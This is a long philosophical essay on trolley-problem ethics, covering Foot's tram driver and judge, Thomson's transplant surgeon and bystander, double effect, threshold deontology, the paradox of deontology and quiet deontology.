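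A consequentialist can give some weight to this difference. If the man on the track has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, steering towards him causes 0.9 expected deaths, while the execution causes one. But 0.1 expected deaths is a small difference when five lives are at stake, and it disappears if both deaths are certain. Foot therefore asks whether aiming at a death matters in itself. In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Ellis (1992) reports Thomas Nagel's argument that it does, because people who aim at an evil let it guide their actions when it ought to repel them. The judge, for instance, must adjust his plans to whatever will kill the man.

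The doctrine does not excuse every unintended death. Foot describes merchants who sold poisonous oil for cooking, and gravediggers who might have sold the same oil to get more customers. Only the gravediggers intended anyone to die, but the merchants were murderers too, because earning a living does not justify killing people even as a side effect.

### Closeness

Foot uses a story about potholers to show how easily someone could abuse the doctrine. A fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping the rest of his party behind him as floodwater rises. If they used dynamite to clear the way, they might claim that his death was a mere side effect, since they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot expects defenders of the doctrine to reject this excuse because the explosion and the death are too close to count separately. They must then explain how close is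 too close. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had raised the same difficulty about an operation in which a surgeon crushes a child's skull during labour to save the mother. Catholic writers said the surgeon intended the child's death, but Hart replied that the death itself did nothing to save her.

In the survival lottery, Y and Z rely on the potholers' excuse when they say that they want A's organs and not his death. Most people will think that removing someone's heart and lungs is too close to killing him for the excuse to work. But the fact that removing them inevitably kills him is not enough to show this, because steering onto the second track also inevitably kills the man there, and by that test the driver would intend his death too.

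The judge could make the same excuse. He only needs the mob to believe that the culprit is dead, and a convincing fake hanging would achieve that just as well. So on the strictest account of intention, he does not intend the man's death either, and the doctrine no longer distinguishes his case from the driver's.

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by revising the doctrine. On his version, harm is harder to justify when agents deliberately involve the victims in something to further their own purposes and the victims are harmed as a result, whether or not the harm itself is useful. The judge involves the framed man in this way, and the surgeons involve A, but the driver has no use for the man on the track. This draws a clearer line, but it replaces the original objection to aiming at death with an objection to using people. It also makes the harm harder to justify when a soldier throws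 himself on a grenade to protect his comrades, though his consent is an obvious reason to treat his case differently.

Moral judgements also seem to influence what we call intentional. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and towards a workman. The workman's death does not help to save the flower, just as the one man's death does not help to save Foot's five. Anyone who says that the flower lover intended to kill but Foot's driver did not is probably relying on a prior judgement that the flower was not worth a life. If we call the judge's killing intentional partly because we already think it wrong, we cannot explain why it is wrong by saying that it was intentional.

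### The hospital gas

Foot had once found the arguments for double effect conclusive. She gave up the doctrine partly because it seemed to fail even where the agent's intention is clear. In her example, a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be only a side effect. Foot nevertheless thinks the hospital may not make the gas, and she expects that his relatives could sue successfully.

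A defender of double effect can reply that the doctrine does not permit every unintended killing, and that the hospital's action may fail the fourth condition. Elizabeth Anscombe, who accepted a strict ban on intentional killing, denied in 1982 that double effect gives anyone permission to turn the trolley. So the gas case does not refute the ban. But the hospital and the tram driver would each save five people by an action that kills one, without intending the death. If saving five justifies the driver's killing but not the hospital's, something other than double effect must explain why.

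Foot also thinks that an absolute ban on intentional killing forbids too much. In one version of the cave story, the fat man's head is inside, so he will drown with the others if they do nothing. She thinks using the dynamite is reasonable in that case, because he will die anyway and the others can live. An absolute ban would require them all to drown.

### Negative and positive duties

Foot came to suspect that the doctrine owed its appeal to a different contrast, between what we do and what we allow. She explains this contrast in terms of *negative duties* not to injure people and *positive duties* to aid them. She thinks there is surely something wrong with most of us for letting people in poor countries starve to death, but that it would be nonsense to deny any moral difference between this and sending them poisoned food. Even a very strict duty to aid people is weaker than a duty not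 to injure them. Parents have a strict duty to feed their children, but they may not commit murder to do it.

The tram driver faces a conflict between two negative duties. He will injure either five men or one, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge faces a conflict between a negative duty not to kill the innocent man and a positive duty to rescue the hostages, whom the rioters will kill if he refuses.

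| Case | Is the one person's death intended? | Duties in conflict | Foot's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram Driver | No | Negative against negative | Steer towards the one |
| Judge | Yes | Negative against positive | Do not frame him |
| Scarce drug | No | Positive against positive | Save the five |
| Killing someone to make a serum | Yes | Negative against positive | Do not kill |
| Hospital gas | No | Negative against positive | Do not make the gas |

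Both explanations fit the first four cases, but only Foot's distinguishes the gas case from the tram case. On her account, as on aggregative consequentialism, the driver should steer towards the one. Mahon notes that Thomson thought in 1976 that the driver may do so but does not have to.

Foot also applies her distinction to a tyrant who threatens to torture five people unless we torture one. If we had to treat this like a choice between rescuing five people and rescuing one, anyone could make it our duty to do something terrible by threatening to do something worse. A "mad murderer, known to keep his promises", could oblige us to kill an innocent person by threatening to kill two. Supporters of double effect answer that if we refuse, only the tyrant intends the torture of the five. Foot reaches the same verdict without mentioning intention, because torturing the one would break a negative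 duty, while saving the five would be giving aid. If we could free either the five or the one from the tyrant's prison, we should free the five, because both options would be giving aid.

A consequentialist can object to giving in because it encourages more threats. That is a good reason for refusing a tyrant who will come back, but not for refusing one who will keep his word and never threaten anyone again. With the second tyrant, an aggregative consequentialist has to torture the one person.

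Foot claims only that it is "not inconsistent" to approve of the driver and condemn the judge, and her distinction establishes this. The distinction will not persuade someone who doubts that injuring people is worse than failing to aid them, because she supports it with further judgements of the same kind.

Foot also doesn't entirely avoid appealing to intention. In a variant of the serum case, we refuse to feed a starving beggar because researchers need bodies. This looks like a failure to give aid, but Foot says we are inclined to see it as a breach of a negative duty. The only apparent reason seems to be that we are aiming at his death. If so, intention helps to decide which kind of duty is at stake, and its role is larger than the "quite subsidiary role" she gives it.

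Her solution also depends on the claim that the driver himself will kill the five if he does not steer away. Thomson later tested this claim by giving the choice to someone other than the driver.

### Five thousand hostages

Foot does not say that the judge must never kill an innocent person, whatever the balance of good and evil. Suppose the mob holds five thousand hostages, or five million. The larger number doesn't change the answer for aggregative consequentialists, who already think he should kill one person to save five, or for absolutists, who think the constraint holds whatever happens. Kant, for example, endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Bernard Williams thought that such situations were beyond morality, but the judge still has to decide what to do.

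Many deontologists prefer a middle position called *threshold deontology*, which holds that a constraint no longer applies when enough lives are at stake. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) discusses Michael Moore's version, in which the killing is then permissible and perhaps even required. Moore compares a constraint to a dam that holds back rising water until the water reaches the top.

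If the threshold were the same for every constraint, the judge would need as great a catastrophe to justify a lie as to justify a killing. More plausibly, the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. It is still unclear how the judge should reason once the number of lives at stake has passed the threshold. Suppose the threshold for killing is 1,000, and there are 1,002 hostages. One execution would free 1,000 of them, and a second would free the other two. The judge should carry out both if only consequences matter past the threshold, but he should stop after the first if the constraint still applies to each killing separately.

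Any exact threshold also has an odd effect just below it. With a threshold of 1,000, the judge must let 999 hostages die, but if there were one more, he could kill one innocent man to save them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Alexander, explains that it may therefore seem permissible to put another person in danger to reach the threshold. A threshold deontologist can refuse to count anyone endangered for this purpose. But if the mob happened to capture a stranger who wandered in by accident, the 999 would still have reason to be glad, because the judge could now save them.

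Ellis argues that nobody can justify putting the threshold at one number rather than another. Suppose terrorists have hijacked a plane with 400 people on board and will blow it up unless I murder someone. If murder is wrong when it saves one person and right when it saves 400, it must become right somewhere in between, perhaps at 27. The fact that 27 deaths are worse than 26 doesn't explain why the threshold is there, because every other step also adds a death. Some philosophers say that a wise person would use judgement, but Ellis replies that judgement needs considerations to work with, and nobody has said what they are. He also doubts that there is a correct number we don't know, since we already know everything that seems relevant about killing one person to save 27.

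Ellis thinks the difficulty arises because the constraint does not come from a concern with consequences, and so shares no common scale with them. He contrasts it with speed limits, which exist to protect life, so we can sensibly ask whether a driver taking a heart attack patient to hospital should break one. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore's reply to Alexander, describes the related worry that thresholds are an alien addition, made only because deontologists are desperate to avoid counterexamples.

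One reply is that the threshold is vague. Five hostages are clearly too few to justify the killing and five million clearly enough, but there need not be an exact number at which it becomes right, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. This makes it less urgent to explain why the threshold is a particular number, such as 27, though a judge still has to decide what to do when there are 500 hostages.

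Martin Peterson (2025) argues that rightness and wrongness come in degrees. If so, the killing might become gradually less wrong as the number of hostages rises, without any sharp change between 26 and 27. Peterson thinks that anyone who gives weight to both duties and consequences should accept this, because otherwise one or the other would determine every verdict. Seidel (2026), in *How to make progress in moral theory*, argues that the conclusion does not follow. Even if Peterson is right about degrees, someone would still have to explain why the killing loses most of its wrongness at around a thousand hostages rather than a million.

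Threshold deontologists can also accept a common scale. Suppose the judge may kill one person if doing so saves at least T others. This rule gives the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism on which he must count a killing of his own as T times as bad as any other death. It is coherent, but it gives up agent-neutrality and leaves T unspecified. Aggregative consequentialism sets T at one, because every life counts equally, and absolutism makes it infinite. There is a reason for each of these values, and any number in between looks arbitrary by comparison. But the judge should frame the man to save two hostages if T is one, and he must let five million people die rather than frame him if T is infinite.

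Consequentialists cannot say exactly how many headaches are as bad as a death either, but they do not conclude that no such number exists. Ellis could answer that headaches and deaths both reduce well-being, so they belong on the same scale, whereas a constraint and a death toll do not. This difference makes it harder to explain how a threshold could have an exact location, but it does not show that there is no threshold. Anyone who is confident that the judge may not kill to save five hostages, and equally confident that he may kill to save five million, has good reason to think the verdict changes somewhere in between, even if nobody can explain where.

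## The surgeon with five patients

When Thomson took up Foot's problem in 1985, she compared the tram driver with a surgeon whose five patients are threatened by illness rather than by a mob. The organs he transplants always take. The five will die unless they get organs today: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he replies, "Sorry. I deeply sympathize, but no." Everyone to whom Thomson described the case thought that the surgeon must not operate without the man's consent.

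Because the young man refuses, the case is not one of self-sacrifice, which many people would admire. His refusal does not change the sum, since the operation saves a net four lives either way. He has also never joined a scheme like Singer's, so he breaks no agreement by refusing.

For the case to work as a test, critics have to add that the patients' organs would not suit one another. Otherwise, the patient with the failing heart could supply the two lungs and two kidneys that the other four need. If he died first and the surgeon used his organs, five of the six people would survive, the same number as if the surgeon killed the visitor. A surgeon who only wants to save lives should then leave the visitor alone. Kamm also stipulates that the visitor is equal to each of the five in every morally relevant respect, so neither his youth nor his usefulness affects the comparison.

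### Lost trust

Utilitarians often reply that the killing would probably come out and scare other patients away from hospitals. Suppose that exposure has probability p and would cost L lives through lost trust. Since the operation saves a net four lives, operating is worse when

pL > 4

With a 1 per cent chance of exposure and 500 lives at stake, the expected loss is five lives, so the surgeon should not operate. Real transplants also sometimes fail. If each succeeds with probability s, the operation saves an expected net 5s − 1 lives. At a success rate of 80 per cent, it saves only three, so a smaller risk of exposure is enough to rule out the operation.

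The surgeon may feel sure that he can keep the secret, but his confidence is probably unwarranted. Chappell (2012) also makes this reply in *Counterexamples to consequentialism*, but accepts that the act may be right if something reliably guarantees that it will cause no long-term harm.

Critics then stipulate that the killing will stay secret. The young man has no family, the surgeon works alone, and the death certificate will give a burst artery as the cause. If the probability of discovery, p, is zero, the argument from lost trust gives no reason to spare him.

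Critics also object that loss of trust in surgeons is the wrong explanation of why the operation is wrong. If L is 500 and the surgeon halves the risk of exposure to 0.5 per cent, perhaps by getting better at forging death certificates, the expected loss falls to 2.5 lives and he has a duty to operate. In a country where nobody trusts surgeons any more, L is close to zero, so the profession's bad reputation strengthens the case for killing patients. Most people think the operation is wrong because of what it does to the young man, whatever happens to hospital attendance afterwards.

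A consequentialist can fairly reply that the formula does count the harm to the healthy man killed for his organs. His death counts as the loss of one whole life, and the consequentialist appeals to lost trust only because the five patients' gains would otherwise outweigh that loss. But this reply doesn't account for his refusal, which matters on this view only if overriding it makes somebody worse off.

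### Rules for surgeons

R. M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) distinguishes two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow firm principles, such as that doctors do not kill their patients. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to decide what to do when principles conflict. A being with complete knowledge and no bias, whom Hare calls the archangel, could reason at the critical level all the time. Surgeons have limited knowledge and are open to bias, so they usually do better to keep to their principles.

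Suppose that a fraction k of the surgeons who think they have found a beneficial killing are right and save a net four lives each, while each of the others costs a net M lives. Letting surgeons act on such beliefs does more good than a ban only if

k > M/(M + 4)

If a mistake loses 36 lives, surgeons would have to be right more than nine times out of ten. Rawling reports that Peter Railton calls the standard for judging acts *objective* consequentialism and the advice to work out the best act every time *subjective* consequentialism.

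Hare must still count the operation as right, because the critics have given their surgeon the archangel's knowledge. Utilitarians would also have to condemn the surgeon in public while privately thinking he had acted rightly. Sidgwick accepted something like this. He thought secrecy could make an otherwise wrong act right, and that people should keep this opinion fairly secret too.

*Rule consequentialists* avoid the split by holding that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. In Brad Hooker's version, from *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), general acceptance means that the overwhelming majority of each new generation has absorbed the rules, and the burdens of teaching them count among the consequences. On this view, the surgeon acts wrongly even if nobody ever finds out what he did, because almost everyone would know about a rule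 that let doctors kill patients in secret.

However, this objection applies to letting doctors decide in private whom to kill, which a public, impartial lottery does not do. Patients would have no reason to avoid hospitals, because no doctor would choose the victim and staying away would not remove them from the draw. A code can therefore forbid doctors to kill patients secretly and still allow officials to kill people selected by lottery. A rule consequentialist has to compare that code with one that forbids both.

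In the population of one million from the earlier sections, 300 people a year die of organ failure. If one donor saves five patients, a lottery saves all 300 by killing 60 donors. With 40 years left to each person, the 240 lives saved on balance add 9,600 years of life, or about three and a half days per person each year. The lottery code is worse if that gain is outweighed by the combined effect of dread, grief, the effort of persuading people to accept the draw, and the decline in healthy habits that Singer predicts. It may well be, especially if we count the effort of teaching the code, as Hooker insists. But then the lottery is wrong because people are hard to train, and it would be right on Harris's imaginary planet, where everyone already accepts it.

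McNaughton and Rawling (1998), in *On Defending Deontology*, call the rules of such a code "ersatz constraints", because accepting them is good only as a means and only in some possible worlds, whereas deontologists think that a real constraint holds in all of them. Smart objected from the other side that refusing to break a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good is mere rule worship. Hooker answers that rule consequentialism does not rest on a prior duty to do as much good as possible, and that we should accept it because it best fits and explains our considered moral judgements. This answers Smart, but because Hooker relies on judgements like the one about the surgeon to support the theory, he cannot use the theory to show that they are correct.

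### Accepting that the surgeon should operate

Other consequentialists accept the verdict in the stipulated case but understand it differently. Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* (1989) attacks both constraints and *options*, which are permissions to do less good than one could. Kagan argues that a constraint can't be supported by the distinction between doing and allowing harm or by the one between intending and foreseeing it, which leaves ordinary morality without a good reason to forbid the operation. Alastair Norcross, in *Morality by Degrees* (2020), denies that consequentialism is fundamentally a theory of right and wrong. On his view, acts are only better or worse than their alternatives. Operating is better than refusing by four lives, and there is no further basic fact about whether the surgeon has a duty to operate.

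In an online essay, *What a way to go*, Chappell tries to make the verdict attractive by comparing two worlds. In one, five patients die for lack of organs and a passer-by lives happily. In the other, the passer-by's head falls off in a freak accident outside the hospital, and a doctor uses his organs to save the five. Presumably we should prefer the second world. God then lets you choose between the worlds by pressing a button, after which you will forget the encounter, and it seems that you should choose the second. In that world, a gust of wind stretches a razor-sharp wire across the path at neck height. Finally, God hands you the wire instead of a button, and you can throw it away or fix it in place yourself. Chappell sees no relevant difference between this and pressing the button, and concludes that in this contrived situation you should kill the passer-by. He adds that real doctors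 should not kill people, because in real life it would not have good expected consequences.

Anyone who has pressed the button will find the last step hard to resist, because pressing it already means knowingly bringing about a man's death. The earlier step, from preferring a world to choosing it, is easier to resist. A critic of consequentialism can be glad that an accident saved five people and still deny that anyone may arrange such accidents. Also, nobody in the story asks the passer-by whether he agrees. If God asked him and he refused, as Thomson's visitor does, many readers would hesitate to press the button, even though his refusal would not change who lives and dies in each world.

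Those who accept the verdict usually say that our horror is about the surgeon's character. Someone who can calmly cut up a healthy patient is probably dangerous, and we should not want doctors like that, even if this act was right. A case in Kamm's lectures suggests that people can judge an act separately from the character of the person who does it. A tram driver turns away from the five only because he wants to kill his enemy on the other track. His motive is vile, but turning still seems permissible. A surgeon who loves his patients and weeps as he operates seems a better man than the driver, but most people would still say that he must not operate.

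It is also unclear what a consequentialist means by blaming the surgeon. Smart judged praise and blame, like other acts, by their consequences, so it could be useful to blame a surgeon who had acted rightly. Mason sets out the familiar objection that the benefits of blaming people cannot settle whether they are responsible for what they did, just as the benefits of a belief cannot justify believing it. A consequentialist can avoid this objection by judging character directly, for instance by asking how much the surgeon cares about other people. But a surgeon who operates only to save five lives may care about other people a great deal.

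Kamm doubts that all consequentialists believe what they say. In her interview with Voorhoeve (2009), *In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality*, she considers people who hold that failing to give $1,000 to save a life is as bad as killing someone, and who say they keep the money because they are weak. Nobody would explain killing someone for $1,000 that way. A consequentialist could reasonably reply that killing for money shows a far worse character than not giving, even if the results are equally bad. But Kamm's point is about how these people see their own conduct, and few of them seem to feel that they have done something as bad as murder.

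### Ranking outcomes from the surgeon's position

Some philosophers try to condemn the surgeon while keeping a consequentialist theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal on which we have a duty not to make the world worse but no duty to make it better, so no duty to save the five can outweigh the duty not to kill the one. It is unclear why anyone who cares about outcomes should accept the first duty but not the second. The operation also makes the world better overall, so a duty not to make the world worse forbids it only if we count the harm the surgeon does and ignore the good.

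Amartya Sen argued in the early 1980s that people in different positions may properly rank the same outcomes differently. Douglas Portmore has developed such a theory, in which what an agent may do depends on which outcomes that agent has most reason to want. As a simple illustration, suppose the surgeon's own ranking counts each killing he commits as an extra loss of c lives. Operating leaves five people alive, for a total of 5 − c, while refusing leaves one alive, for a total of 1. He should refuse if c is greater than 4.

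This theory keeps only one of the original formula's three claims, that only outcomes matter. It gives up agent-neutrality, because the ranking now depends on who is doing the ranking. It also gives up the claim that the sum of well-being determines how good an outcome is, because c stands for something other than anybody's loss of well-being. The theory may be right about the surgeon, but it does not defend aggregative consequentialism.

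Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that philosophers who make this kind of move lose what made consequentialism compelling. In his view, its appeal comes from seeing actions in terms of their outcomes, so that killing and letting die look alike. Someone who ranks killing as worse has put the distinction back. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* makes a related objection, that these theories imitate constraints with the same feature that non-consequentialists use to produce them. Portmore could answer that explaining every duty in terms of what we have reason to want is still an advantage. But this is an advantage only if we can tell what the surgeon has reason to want without first deciding what he ought to do.

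### One killing to prevent five

Consequentialists can also use the surgeon case against their critics. When the five patients are victims of attempted murder, as in the variant from the first section, there will be five killings if the surgeon refuses to operate and one if he operates. Anyone who forbids the operation because killing is so terrible has to explain why the surgeon should not prevent as many killings as he can. Philosophers call this the *paradox of deontology*.

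Robert Nozick raised the problem in 1974, and Samuel Scheffler developed it in 1982. Burri (2016), in *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference*, explains it by asking what rights are for. If people have a right not to be killed because killings are bad and ought not to happen, that right defeats its own purpose when it stops us from reducing the number of killings. Adding another value to the theory does not help. McNaughton and Rawling call consequentialism a vacuum cleaner because it can absorb whatever value a critic proposes. If operating on the young man shows disrespect for persons, for example, a consequentialist can agree and then ask why the surgeon should not commit one act of disrespect to prevent five. In a doctoral thesis, Bruns (2021) distinguishes four interpretations of the puzzle, which focus on concern, goals, preferences and value.

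A natural answer is that each person is responsible only for his own killings, so the surgeon should refuse to kill and leave the murderer to answer for the five deaths. But Thomson had already described a surgeon who cannot give this answer.

### The surgeon who poisoned his patients

In Thomson's first version, the surgeon was overworked last autumn and had to dispense drugs because his assistants were ill. He carelessly gave the five patients who now need organs a chemical that destroys the lungs of some people, the kidneys of others and the hearts of others. In her second version, he knew that all five had named him in their wills, and he poisoned them for the money. He now repents, but if he does not save them, he will have murdered five people, and he can save them only by killing the young man.

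Thomson thinks the surgeon clearly must not operate. But a constraint that required each person to minimize his own killings would require him to operate, since he will have killed one person if he operates and five if he does not. The agent-relative ranking above has the same problem. For this surgeon, operating gives 5 − c and refusing gives 1 − 5c, so operating is better by 4 + 4c, and his reason to kill the young man grows with the weight he gives to his own killings. Sen and Portmore could avoid this by making the ranking depend on the time as well as the agent, so that a killing the surgeon would commit now counts for more than one he began last autumn. But that looks even more like a constraint restated as a ranking.

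The case also challenges the idea that the tram driver may turn because killing five is worse than killing one. Thomson still accepts this comparison, and agrees that if the surgeon refuses to operate, he will have done something worse than if he had operated. But she denies that this settles what he may do. His choices now are to kill one person or to let it become true that he has killed five. If the young man's right forbids killing him to save five lives, it can hardly permit killing him to save five lives and improve the surgeon's "moral record". She contrasts this surgeon with a second one who must now either poison five people or operate on one. The second surgeon may operate, because both killings are still in the future, as they are for the tram driver.

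Thomson says the present tense matters because an agent always has to ask what he may do here and now. This is true, but the past often affects what someone may do now. People who break things have to pay for them, and the surgeon who poisoned the five surely owes them more than another doctor would. Perhaps he should even give them his own organs, if a colleague could do the operation. But his guilt gives the five a claim against him, not against the young man, who had nothing to do with the poisoning. That explains better than the present tense does why the surgeon may not take the young man's organs to save them.

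### Inviolability

Kamm and Nagel try to answer the paradox by giving rights a different purpose. On Kamm's view, which Burri defends, rights express people's moral status. Part of that status is being *inviolable*, meaning that others may not harm us without our consent, even for a greater good. How inviolable we are depends on what others are permitted to do to us, not on what they actually do. A murderer who kills five people ignores their status but does not lower it. But if the surgeon may cut up the young man, then others may cut up anyone, including the five patients, when that would save more lives. Refusing to operate therefore does not sacrifice the five patients' inviolability to protect the young man's.

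Burri connects this status with our ability to run our own lives. She quotes Warren Quinn, who thought a morality that let others kill us whenever it was collectively best would treat each person as "a cell in the collective whole". Following Kamm, she adds that people are also feeling creatures who care whether they live or die. The number who survive therefore matters somewhat, which explains why inviolability may have limits.

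Michael Otsuka objects that being in charge of one's own life includes being able to enforce one's rights. A permission to kill one bystander to stop several murders would make everyone slightly less inviolable, but it would make their rights easier to enforce and might, on balance, leave them more in charge of their lives. Burri replies that enforcement rights hold against attackers and do not extend to innocent third parties. A comparison with countries makes this plausible, since a sovereign state may repel an invasion but does not become more sovereign by being allowed to seize a neutral neighbour's territory to do so. Otsuka's objection also applies only where somebody has violated the patients' rights, whereas Thomson's original patients are merely ill and have nobody to enforce their rights against.

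Nagel (1995), in *Personal Rights and Public Space*, defends rights by appealing to the value of inviolability. He thinks it is bad for people to suffer certain harms, and a further evil if morality permits others to inflict them. He argues that everyone would be worse off without rights, so there are rights. Nagel admits that this is a curious form of argument, since we cannot usually conclude that something is true because it would be better if it were, but he suggests that it may still have a place in ethics.

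McNaughton and Rawling disagree. Even if it would be good to be inviolable, it does not follow that we are, and adopting a different morality cannot make us so. It is also not obvious that we would be worse off without rights, because people might then suffer fewer of the harms that rights forbid. They also think the argument is close to circular, because "inviolability" seems to be just another name for having rights. They prefer to treat constraints as basic. On their view, people have direct claims on one another, as a creditor has on a debtor, and these claims do not come from a duty to increase the good. They point out that consequentialists also have to treat something as basic, and that most of them take it as obvious that all moral reasons come from value.

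The objections to Nagel are convincing. They have less force against Kamm's account if she uses inviolability to explain what a constraint is, rather than to prove that constraints exist. Her account shows that a constraint against killing one person to prevent five killings is coherent, but a consequentialist can accept this and still see no reason to believe that there is such a constraint.

### What should onlookers want?

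A newer dispute is about what everyone else should hope the surgeon does, rather than what he may do. On what Dougherty calls the textbook view, constraints are agent-relative because each of us has a special concern with not killing anyone ourselves. Dougherty challenges this view and defends the possibility of an agent-neutral deontology. *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) reports a similar challenge from Kieran Setiya, who observes that when we should not harm one person to benefit others, we should generally not want anyone else to do it either. If everyone should want the surgeon to refuse, that preference is agent-neutral.

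Setiya concludes from this that a consequentialist need not kill one person to prevent five killings. In *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017), he defines consequentialism as the view that you should do whatever has the consequences you should prefer, and that which consequences you should prefer does not depend on who you are. On this definition, a consequentialist can prefer five killings to one killing that prevents five. Such a person is not an aggregative consequentialist, because the sum of well-being favours the one killing. Cox and Hammerton argue in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints* (2021) that his account fails to capture some features of constraints.

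Chappell argues against the preference itself. The draft *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) starts with five people who are each about to murder someone and a protagonist who may be able to stop them by killing a sixth person, then compares four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the protagonist does | Number killed |
|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person and stops the murders | 1 |
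| Failed Prevention | Kills one person but fails to stop the murders | 6 |
| Six Killings | Kills one person for fun | 6 |

The argument has four premises:

1. If the protagonist must not kill, everyone should prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
2. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly better than Failed Prevention, where "vastly" means by more than the difference that one ordinary murder makes. The protagonist does the same thing in both, and in the second five more people die for nothing.
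3. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings, because trying to save people is no worse than killing for fun.
4. Five Killings is better than Six Killings only by one ordinary murder.

These premises cannot all be true. If Five Killings has a value of −5 and Six Killings a value of −6, then One Killing to Prevent Five is below −5 by the first premise, and Failed Prevention is no lower than −6 by the third. The difference between them is therefore less than the disvalue of one ordinary murder, although five more people die in Failed Prevention. Chappell (2022) concludes that people who want constraints respected cannot care enough about whether the five survive. *Preference and Prevention* presents this as a reason to reject constraints altogether.

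Setiya defended the first premise by considering the events in order. He thinks that people who will die unless someone wrongly kills an innocent person are already as badly off as people who will die regardless. On his view, "the damage has been done", and the additional killing makes things worse. Chappell answers that if the damage has been done, little is gained by saving the five. This reply is strong because once the sixth person is dead, anyone who cares about the five will desperately hope that they live.

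A deontologist might instead refuse to rank all four outcomes on one scale. On this view, the first premise concerns what to want someone to do when he is deciding whether to kill, and the second concerns what to hope for once he has killed. Chappell would insist that we can still ask which whole course of events is preferable. The argument is therefore strongest against philosophers such as Setiya, who explain what we should do in terms of what we should prefer. McNaughton and Rawling think that what is right is largely independent of what is good, so they can reject the first premise without giving up the constraint.

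### Quiet deontology

A drawback of this response is that somebody who forbids the killing but prefers its outcome has to hope that the surgeon acts wrongly. Chappell calls this position *quiet* deontology, in contrast to the *robust* kind, whose supporters want everyone to respect constraints. *Replacing unfortunate norms* illustrates the appeal of quiet deontology with a newspaper report that somebody actually had to choose between killing one person and letting five die. Before reading further, a decent person would supposedly hope to learn that only one had died.

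In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, Chappell says that nearly every deontologist who commented on his paper accepted the quiet view, with Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon as exceptions. One journal rejected the paper as uninteresting because its editors or referees thought nobody held the robust view. Chappell thinks the quiet view has odd consequences. Suppose that several quiet deontologists and one utilitarian vote on whether a robot should push a man in front of a trolley to save five. The deontologists may not want to vote for the killing, but they have no reason to vote against it, so they should abstain and let the utilitarian decide. He thinks they should also stop treating the wrongness of beneficial policies, such as markets in kidneys, as a reason to oppose them. Quiet deontologists could answer that real policies that violate rights seldom bring the promised benefits, but this would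 not help them in cases where the benefits are stipulated.

The quiet view also fits the case of Thomson's surgeon less well than it fits the newspaper report. Suppose a nurse walks in as the surgeon is about to sedate the young man. Most people think she should stop him, and few would want her to hope that he finishes before anyone else arrives. A quiet deontologist could say that she has a duty to protect the young man even though she should prefer him to die, but that is a strange state of mind for someone protecting a patient. So deontologists who want to keep the ordinary judgement about the nurse have good reason to look for an answer to Chappell's argument rather than simply accept its conclusion about what to prefer.

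A further challenge appeals to each person's chance of survival. *The best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, an online essay from May 2026, discusses an argument by Kowalczyk about three people hidden in suitcases. One is above a trolley track and two are on it, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the upper suitcase onto the track would kill the person inside but save the other two. It would reduce each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three, so all three have reason to want you to push. Deontologists disagree about whether pushing is permissible, and Kowalczyk argues that both sides face serious problems.

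The surgeon could face a similar choice. Suppose all six people are asleep behind curtains, and a machine can find the healthy visitor, remove his organs and save the other five. Using it would reduce each person's risk of death from five in six to one in six. A deontologist who permits this must explain why it becomes wrong once someone looks behind the curtains and recognises the visitor, while one who forbids it must deny all six a better chance of survival. Forbidding it is easier to defend if consent matters as well as prospects. If the six had agreed to the machine before falling asleep, the case would resemble Singer's voluntary lottery. If nobody asked them, they would have had a reason to agree but would not have consented, and Thomson's visitor refused when he knew he would lose his life.

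## The bystander at the switch

In 1976, Thomson first gave the choice to someone other than Foot's driver. As Mahon recounts, she gave it to Frank, a passenger whose driver has just died of shock. She later replaced Frank with a passer-by. According to Hallvard Lillehammer's introduction to *The Trolley Problem* (2023), she did this to make it quite clear that the person choosing had not set the trolley in motion.

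In Thomson's 1985 version you are strolling beside the track. The driver saw five workmen ahead and stamped on the brakes, but they failed and he fainted. Next to you is a switch that will turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. If you throw the switch, you kill one man. If you leave it alone, you kill nobody and let five die. You face the same conflict between a negative and a positive duty as the surgeon does, so on Foot's account you must not touch the switch. Thomson thinks you may throw it, and argues:

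1. If killing one person is worse than letting five die, the bystander may not turn the trolley.
2. The bystander may turn the trolley.
3. Therefore killing one is not worse than letting five die, and this cannot explain why the surgeon may not operate.

She admits that the driver and the bystander differ. The trolley company has made the driver responsible for people's safety, while the bystander is a private person who happens to be there. But she thinks that anyone who sees a trolley, a boulder or an avalanche heading for five people may deflect it towards one, if other things are equal. They might not be, since the five could be gangsters in workmen's clothes who have tied their victim to the side track, but the driver could make the same mistake.

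Aggregative consequentialists can treat the driver and the bystander alike, since four more people survive if either of them turns the trolley. Their critics have to explain why the bystander may kill one person to save five when the surgeon may not.

### Using a person as a means

Thomson first considers Kant's principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means. The surgeon seems to break it, because he uses the young man's body to save the others. To make the idea more precise, she proposes that an agent uses one person to save five only if the agent could not have saved the five had that person gone out of existence just beforehand. The surgeon would have no organs to transplant if the young man vanished, but the bystander could still turn the trolley if the workman vanished, and nobody would die.

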